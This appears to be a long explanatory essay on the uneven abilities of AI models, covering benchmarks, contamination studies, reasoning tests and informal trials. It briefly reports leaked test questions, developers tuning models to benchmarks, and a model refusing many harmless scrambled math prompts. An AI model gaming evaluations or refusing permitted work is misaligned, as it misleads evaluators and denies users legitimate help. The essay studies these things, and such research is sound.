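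The researchers gave the exam to 18 models and asked each question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family at least once. Under the exam's stricter main score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts, sixteen correct answers in all. On that score the same five models averaged 85.8%.

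OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score of the five, at 92.4%, and Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%, even though it too had solved more than 98% of the families at least once. With only 136 families, a score near 90% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

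### How a high success rate turns into a much lower one

Researchers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k for the share that it solves in all k attempts. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and that each attempt is independent of the others, like separate throws of a die. Then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

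pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. The chance of succeeding every time falls further as the test requires more attempts.

| Success on one attempt | All 4 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% |

If errors on Humanity's First Exam were independent, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly on a single attempt would get all sixteen answers right for about 61% of families. The top five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one attempt, would be expected to reach 70% but reached 92.4%. The models' errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families.

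Astra's errors were bunched together. It got 2.2% of its answers wrong overall, and 7.6% of its sets of sixteen contained at least one error, so roughly 29% of the answers in those sets were wrong (2.2 divided by 7.6), or between four and five out of sixteen. If the errors had been independent, the failed sets would have averaged just over one wrong answer each. Astra therefore seems to be dependable on more than nine families in ten and unreliable on the rest, where it is still right about 70% of the time. That is better than guessing but worse than one would expect from a system that had a skill people find trivial.

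The bunching of errors also matters for models that carry out long tasks on their own. Rojas warns that small error rates can add up until a model fails most tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it fails more than half of 23-step tasks. But if the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, a long task without those steps will usually succeed, while a short task with just one of them may fail almost a third of the time.

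### What the exam can and cannot establish about easy tasks

The exam does not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers selected questions that models had answered incorrectly. A question could also qualify quite easily by chance. The five reference models made twenty attempts at each question in total, and one error was enough for the question to qualify. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of a random slip, 46% of questions that posed no real difficulty would have qualified.

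However, some of the models that took the exam were newer than those in the reference group, and may no longer have had some of the weaknesses that got questions selected. A low score for a new model is therefore more informative than the selection alone would suggest, because nobody chose the questions for that model's particular mistakes. The selection also doesn't explain away the individual failures. The neon sign question, which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, is still easy, and several companies' models get it wrong.

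Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. If that average covers just the final seeds, one of the four raters was wrong on more than a third of them, though not necessarily the same rater each time. Some of these errors were probably carelessness, and others may have come from the questions. The coffee mug question, for example, asks about mugs "in the forefront" of the picture, and people could reasonably disagree about where the forefront ends. Because the human figure is for single attempts, it can't be compared with the 85.8%.

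People rarely give different answers when asked the same trivial question twice. A person who counts four mugs today will count four tomorrow, and will usually notice a miscount on looking again. Part of the contrast with language models comes from the testing conditions. People remember their earlier answers, whereas a model starts afresh on each attempt, and the software deliberately adds some randomness. Always choosing the most probable word would remove most of that randomness and make the answers more consistent, but the model would then repeat the same mistake whenever the wrong answer was the most probable one. This still leaves unexplained why the network gives a wrong count a substantial probability when the question is so easy.

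Failing a variant of a question is stronger evidence of a missing ability than failing a repeat of the same question. The four versions in a family share the same logic, so a person who understands how to solve one can solve the other three. If a model gets one version right every time and another wrong every time, randomness can't be the reason. A natural explanation for the difference in competence is that the model has learned something tied to the surface features of the question. The family score combines inconsistency across repeats with inconsistency across variants, so it doesn't directly measure how often this happens.

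### Why the visual failures look more serious

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of them and miscounted objects in 23%. Visual errors are still about twice as common as all others after adjusting for the fact that 58% of the prompts include pictures.

Kelly and colleagues also found that more reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. When a model gets a text question wrong and then solves it with more time to reason, it had the ability and did not use enough of it. But extra reasoning about a picture can only work on what the network has already taken in. If the network never registered one of the mugs, more reasoning won't recover it. Of the abilities this exam tests, perception is the most likely to be missing, or at least seriously weak.

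Two of the checks could test that conclusion. Giving the models a written description of each picture would show whether they could answer once they had the right information. Giving them tools would also help, because a model that can run code can enlarge part of an image. Kelly and colleagues deliberately excluded tools so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it.

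Models get some visual questions wrong on every attempt. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a benchmark that the AI company built with Scale AI to test models on what people understand about a scene without deliberate thought. One picture shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. All three also said every time that the chains on a horse-drawn plough were slack, although they were taut.

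Repeating these questions does not help, so these failures are better candidates for a missing ability than most of those in Google DeepMind's exam. Models from three companies also gave the same wrong answer, which suggests a shared cause. But Elorian chose the examples to illustrate its benchmark, so they don't show how common such failures are. The answer key is also more likely to be wrong about whether a chain looks tight or a shelf looks full than about how many mugs there are.

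### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known study that Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, shows what can go wrong when testers skip the checks. The study tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using puzzles that the researchers could make larger one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together without their own partner.

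The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how such models reason, and many commentators concluded that the models did not reason at all.

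Critics soon found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. They also found that the automatic scoring counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure, including a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible.

The other fault was that some puzzles required answers longer than a model could write. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list all of them. If a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), twelve discs require about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so it could not have written out the solution for thirteen discs even if it could work out every move.

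The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, and they wrote one easily. This rebuttal was weaker than it seemed at the time, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory. Lawsen later explained that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. One was the claim that models ran out of room to write the moves at about seven or eight discs, which is far too low.

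Compounding errors also explain part of the apparent collapse. One wrong move spoils the whole solution, so the test is a kind of pass^k with a very large k. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs 2% of the time. Its accuracy on each move would be the same throughout, even though a graph of these results would look like a sudden loss of the ability to reason.

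Some of the original findings held up. Models failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves and perhaps 2,500 tokens, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and still found trouble at about eight discs. But the models easily solved River Crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only solvable puzzles.

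Another result from the Apple study is hard to explain by length or small slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Tower of Hanoi is much more common in books and on the web, and Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. That fits the different-competence reading, though it is one comparison on models that are now well over a year old.

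### The Stroop test

Psychologists have used the Stroop test since the 1930s to measure executive control, the ability to override an automatic response. People see the name of one colour printed in another, such as the word "red" in blue ink, and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that the conflict slows them down, but they still usually answer correctly.

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave language models pictures of lists of such words. By the time PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026, it covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to heise online's *Stroop effect*. The models did well on lists of five words but much worse on longer ones, Neuroscience News reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 80% right on lists of ten, although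 it recognised the Stroop test without being told. Patel and colleagues put human accuracy at 97% over 1,500 words.

The study included good controls, which in effect changed the input format. The models named the colours perfectly when the words matched the ink or were replaced by rows of the letter X. They also read the words almost perfectly when asked to read them instead. So they could see the colours, read the text and handle the size of the picture. But when all the words conflicted with their colours, accuracy at naming the colours fell to between 57% and 75%.

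One control fits the researchers' explanation less well. Accuracy was also only 75% when the coloured words were neutral office terms, which don't conflict with any colour, so any readable word seems to have lowered accuracy. Part of the difficulty may be keeping track of each colour's position in a list of words, which is a different problem from failing to suppress a wrong answer.

Patel and colleagues concluded that the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, lacks executive control. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports the further inference that models lack something necessary for AGI. Both conclusions depend on the failure persisting when models reason more, when they use tools, and when better models are tested.

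GPT-5 solved the test almost perfectly in its "Thinking" mode, where it wrote and ran code. Digital Today reports that the researchers regarded this as a way around the problem, not an improvement in the model's cognition. They have a good point about what the network can do by itself, because a program that measures the colour of pixels never reads the word and so has no automatic response to override. But the system as a whole can clearly do the task. The result doesn't show how well GPT-5 would have done with more reasoning but no code.

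Allan (2026) reports in *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* that critics also objected to the main tests for using outdated models. The tests included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both came out in 2024. Results from an old model can show that a weakness existed, but a claim about the architecture has to hold for newer and larger models that share it.

There is some evidence that it does not. *CogBattery* (2026) compared language models with people on a range of psychological tests, including a text version of the Stroop test. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself in 37.6% of the conflicting trials, compared with 4.2% for people. This looks very much like a failure to suppress an automatic response,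 and it occurred in every family of models.

In models with at least 27 billion weights, however, the extra interference compared with people was about nine percentage points, and it appeared in only four of the nine models. None of the nine made any false alarms on another test of control, which requires responding to some signals and holding back on others, while people made them 21.4% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a text version removes the time pressure that causes many human errors. But if the architecture itself ruled out executive control, making the network larger should not have helped this much.

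Humanity's First Exam provides newer evidence on a closely related skill. Thirteen of its families test whether a model can follow instructions that require suppressing its natural output, and eight test whether it can handle symbols strictly by rule, ignoring their meaning. The five best models solved all 21 of these families at least once without running code.

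## Checking whether a success shows a general ability

A right answer can overstate what a model is able to do, just as a wrong answer can understate it. A learner driver who has practised only on the examiner's usual route may pass the test and still be unsafe elsewhere. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics more than they care about its score on any particular mathematics benchmark. If the different-competence reading is right, many of a model's successes should be like the learner driver's, and its scores should fall sharply on unfamiliar problems.

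### Three ways a high score can mislead

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, or close copies of them, so the model can answer from memory. According to The Yale Review's essay, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones.

A developer can also raise a score without using the test questions, by training the model on many similar ones or by tuning its answers to whatever the scoring rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". The model gains a real skill, but one that may be much narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

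Shortcuts are harder to spot because they can arise even when no questions have leaked and no developer is chasing a score. The Yale Review's essay describes a neural network from 2018 that distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions very accurately. Photographs of malignant lesions often had a ruler in them, and the network had partly learned to look for rulers. In a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler, it would presumably have raised many false alarms.

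| Problem | What the model may have learned | Matching check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Answers to particular questions | Use unpublished questions | New questions may rely on material the model has already read |
| Training aimed at the test | The test's usual format and kinds of question | Alter the questions | The altered version may simply be harder |
| Shortcuts | A clue that happens to accompany the right answer | Probe what the model has internalised, for example by teaching it a related task | The model may lack information that the new task requires |

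### Leaked questions in recent models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found a simple way to expose contamination in base models, which have been through pretraining only. The researchers gave each of four base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test, along with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval with their reference solutions, and one copy included the original's misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

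The researchers then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is harsh because a model might well have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100 to 4, and its programming ability is surely better than that. But a model may also have trained on questions it never recited, so even the corrected average could be too high.

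There are also signs of leaks in models that have had further training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model tasks to carry out on a computer and grades the results with hidden tests. One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers had the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions for this task, the list included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions don't give any. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so this case by itself could be a good guess. But hidden rules appeared in the model's output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also found that the model kept following a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it, which is difficult to explain as guessing.

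To measure how much such familiarity helps, Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models lost about a fifth of their original scores. Some of that loss may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder, so familiarity probably contributed less than a fifth.

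Not every benchmark shows signs of inflated scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, has public and private question sets. Across 47 model configurations, the abilities estimated from the two sets correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public set. Researchers therefore have to check for contamination separately for each model on each test.

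Keeping questions private doesn't always ensure that a success shows a general ability. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private test in clinical genomics whose questions come from published case reports. A model may have read the reports even though it has never seen the test. New questions can also follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning they were supposed to require. Testers have to change the pattern to detect this.

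### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant detail

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the 5,000 new problems, which required the same reasoning as the originals. For another variant, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

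In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
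|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not reasoning logically but imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that part of the study with 20 of the open-weight models, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a different, defensible statistical test.

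Długosz and colleagues did not examine the variant with an irrelevant detail, and GPT-4o's fall of 32 points on it is far too large to be noise. Showing models eight worked solutions to the same problem without the distracting statement did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models had learned to turn statements into operations, for example by multiplying when a discount was mentioned in any context. That would be a shortcut like the ruler, since it works on ordinary school problems, where nearly every number is there to be used.

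People learn the same habit at school, however, and some of the altered problems encourage it. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Models subtracted the donated items, and a careful student might do the same. Part of the drop may therefore come from a reasonable guess about what the question meant.

### How later models do on altered problems

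More recent models are much better at ignoring irrelevant material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, producing 4,473 tests. One alteration inserted irrelevant sentences on the same topic. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the originals and 96.6% with the added sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% and 94.7%. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. This isn't an exact repeat of GSM-NoOp, because the inserted sentences are different and the scores with them give more weight to heavily altered problems. But the results suggest that the weakness was not a fixed property of language models, since two models from 2025 hardly showed it.

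Stronger models still failed on another of Golsefid's alterations, which gave problems an impossible premise. The right response was to point this out, but the three commercial models did so only 7% to 8% of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections. But with the same prompt, models recognised 92% to 95% of the problems that lacked essential information. They seem to have learned to look for missing numbers without checking whether the situation makes sense.

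In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used much harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, for instance by reversing the letters of each word or alternating the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the scrambling, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, so its low score shows little about its mathematical ability. These results are good evidence that the strongest models don't depend on the usual appearance of a problem. They are weaker evidence that the models don't rely on memory, because a model that has unscrambled an old competition problem might still recognise it.

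### Probing what a model has learned

A model could pass every test with altered questions and still rely on patterns that work only for one type of task. Johannes Kepler, for example, found geometric rules that predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained those rules with laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's laws.

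They simulated planets moving around their suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. It became extremely good at predicting the next position in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on a related task, which was to give the gravitational force on the planet at each point. Newton's formula for the force is short:

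F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had based its predictions on this law should have needed only a few examples to learn the new task. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points for our solar system, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, with no distance in it. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of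 rules of thumb that did not carry over to the new task.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move.

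The comparison in the orbit experiment was not entirely fair. The force formula includes the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. The positions given to the transformer contained very little information about that mass, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on it. This could explain why the transformer got the size of the force wrong, but not why some of its implied formulas left out distance, which it could work out from the positions.

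This network is also very different from a chatbot. GPT-3 had about 1,600 times as many weights, and the orbit network read only coordinates. Its training never rewarded it for representing forces, whereas a language model reads textbooks that state Newton's law and solve problems with it. The experiment does show that a model can predict nearly perfectly without having learned the underlying law. For a model trained on thousands of tasks on the same subject, learning the law might be the most efficient way to do them all, and a result from one narrow task can't settle whether such a model learns it.

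### Open problems solved in 2026

The new mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence that models do more than repeat what they have read. AI has settled several famous questions besides the Riemann hypothesis, and the introduction to *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists them.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that a fluid obeying the standard equations of flow can start out smooth and break down after a finite time. Another result concerns percolation, the study of networks in which each link is open with some fixed probability. An infinite connected cluster appears above a critical probability, and AI proved that there is no such cluster at exactly that probability on a grid of any dimension from two up. A third result disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a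 plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Experts guided some of this work, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but Chandra and colleagues note that the people who wrote the prompts sometimes had no formal training in mathematics. The proofs combine known techniques, but so do most proofs by mathematicians, and finding a combination that everyone had missed for decades is much of what people mean by mathematical ability. A more serious limitation is that companies announce the problems their models solve, not the ones on which they fail, so a list of solved problems is weak evidence of how reliably a model copes with a new one.

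### Fifty unpublished physics problems

TheoPhysEval provides the missing success rate, but for easier problems. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A leading expert in the speciality could do a typical one in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would take considerably longer. Each had a numerical answer that was practically impossible to guess. The researchers asked for the hardest problems the specialists could think of and kept those that AI could solve, so the selection did not favour failures, unlike the selection for Google DeepMind's exam of elementary questions.

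Each of five models got one attempt at each problem and could write and run code. In one condition, the models could also search the web.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists later found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were correct. No model solved the remaining problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. Because there were only 50 problems and a single run, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%.

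Many of the problems are research-level versions of the altered questions. The specialists often took a calculation from one of their papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. In one case, the published calculation was for a five-dimensional spacetime and the new problem was for a four-dimensional one. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake much like subtracting the small kiwis. Astra adapted the calculation correctly. So in the same test, the weaker models behaved as the different-competence reading predicts, but the strongest model did not.

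The results without web search show that memory still plays a large part. Astra solved 46 problems without looking anything up, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature. In most cases, though, the models can't have memorised the answers. The researchers do not rule out leaks entirely, because some of the specialists had used AI tools when they worked out their solutions. But it would take a great many leaks to account for 49 correct answers, and leaks can't explain the cases where Astra was right and the specialist's solution was wrong.

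Stored answers are therefore not a credible explanation of the best models' results in mathematics and physics. The different-competence reading could still be true in a narrower form, in which models generalise well only in fields where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them on huge numbers of such tasks. Every problem in TheoPhysEval has a definite answer, and Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems that need known techniques and no great originality. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and when asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers say that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

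### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

There is much less evidence about work without a checkable answer, and most of it is informal. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes several tasks that Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, gave to Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. He chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, without a comparison group or scoring rule.

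The hardware task was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable examined the code of the keyboard's two control apps and figured out how to light the keys and detect the player's moves. It then wrote six games, which worked the first time. This is a good example of coping with an unfamiliar device, but it is only partly outside the fields in which models were already strong, because it is also programming, where a model can run its code to see whether it works.

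For the business task, Mollick asked for a company that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning, before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and it estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped at a demonstration, partly because he feared that the business would take customers' money and give them a poor service in return. The trial therefore tested planning and research, but not whether Fable could find customers, keep them and deal with whatever went wrong.

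The literature task came closest to testing taste. The poet W. H. Auden assigned some 6,000 pages of reading for a course he gave at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick asked Fable to recreate the course so that it was engaging and not punishing. The resulting website covers the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotates poems with what Auden had written about them. Mollick thinks people would have needed months to make the site. He found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems, although those systems might miss some of the same errors as Fable.

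Getting there took several corrections. The request was for something fun, but Fable's first version was an accurate, joyless website for a fifteen-week course, with tests. When Mollick complained, it produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered without using what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but had not found any of them on its own.

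Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste. Human designers also misjudge what a client wants. The quick fixes suggest that Fable could write something livelier and consult Auden's views, but it lacked the judgement to see that the work needed this. A mathematician's assistant can leave that judgement to a proof checker, but no such program exists for a website about poetry, so Mollick had to judge the work himself.

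## Finding what causes the peaks and the gaps

Uneven profiles may arise partly because developers can train a model much harder on work that a computer can grade, and work such as Fable's website has no automatic check. Other proposed causes are the mix of training data, the form in which text and pictures reach the network, and that a model stops learning when its training ends. Separate causes would favour the gaps reading, while a common cause, such as poor generalisation beyond the training data, would favour the different-competence reading.

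### Rewards that a computer can check

The best-known explanation is in Karpathy's short essay *Verifiability*, which Willison (2025) quoted. Karpathy argues that a network can become extremely good at anything it can practise. To practise a task, the system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Programming exercises meet all three requirements, but merger negotiations meet none, because nobody can restart the talks, each attempt takes months, and people may argue for years about whether the deal was good.

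Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2 out of 100 attempts. The automatic check picks out those two, and the developers adjust the weights to make their steps more likely. After many rounds, the model may solve the problem most of the time, although nobody has shown it how. A model that only imitates human text needs someone to have written down a good solution. Practice doesn't have that limit, and Karpathy thinks it could make models better than the best experts in mathematics and code. He expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

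There is some evidence that this kind of training accounts for much of the recent progress. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysts' newsletter, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the differences between those models came mostly from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-5's large gain over GPT-4 in mathematics on the Hendrycks test fits this account, but the two models differ in other ways that could also explain the gain.

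A better comparison would hold the subject constant and change only whether a computer can check the result. Karpathy gave an informal example in a talk published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). He finds that models write code that works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked them to simplify a small program for training language models, and they could not do it. Automatic tests reward code that runs, and Karpathy suspects that nothing in the training rewards elegance. The contrast is within programming, so a shortage of programming text can't explain it, though the evidence is only one expert's impression.

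Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this, because he thinks developers can make almost any task checkable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of language models judge a piece of writing. His view supports the gaps reading, since it implies that each weakness is something developers could train models to overcome but haven't yet.

But rewards only explain where the peaks are. The gaps remain because practice mainly improves abilities fairly close to the one practised. If practising mathematics also improved a model's judgement, taste and visual perception, rewarding mathematics alone would raise the whole profile. In Karpathy's account, abilities that developers can't reward have to come from imitation or generalisation, and he is not confident about generalisation.

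### The mixture of training data

Developers also choose a model's training data. Karpathy gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributes the improvement to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining text, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. He was speaking from memory, and said only that he thought the addition of the chess data was public information.

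Karpathy concludes that a model is strong where a task is checkable and "labs care". Code is both checkable and valuable, so laboratories build many training tasks for it, while they leave many other checkable tasks out of training. A summary of the talk, which Karpathy had a language model write, turns this into a rough formula that predicts the size of a peak by multiplying verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Taken literally, the formula predicts almost no peak where any one of the four is close to zero. Karpathy's own example of chess does not fit, because chess has little economic value for an AI company, so the formula works better as a list of influences.

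The chess story also weakens the gaps reading less than it seems to. People, too, get good at chess by playing it, and this does little for unrelated skills such as cooking. A system's performance on an easy task missing from its training data matters more. Outsiders can't check this for a commercial model, because they don't know what is in the data, but they can for a network they train themselves.

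### Bhatia's sliding-tile puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) did this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invented a language of 17 symbols: 15 for the tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop. A sentence starts with 16 symbols that describe a scrambled board, then lists the tiles to move in order, and ends with the full stop when the puzzle is solved.

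Bhatia generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. The network had no other training data. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training data covered about 0.00001% of them.

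Bhatia next gave it a board one move away from the solution. The network made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move, which lost the game. It did the same with an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The network did very well on the kind of board it had trained on, but its accuracy fell as the boards became easier. It had trained on random boards, which are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none. A human learner would normally do worse as the boards became harder.

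Yet the network had met nearly solved boards in one sense, since every solution passes through one just before the last move. In the tests, the network made that last move correctly almost 3,000 times and failed only when the same position came at the start. It had apparently learned to continue a solution as the program would, rather than to work out what a given position requires. The different-competence reading predicts this pattern.

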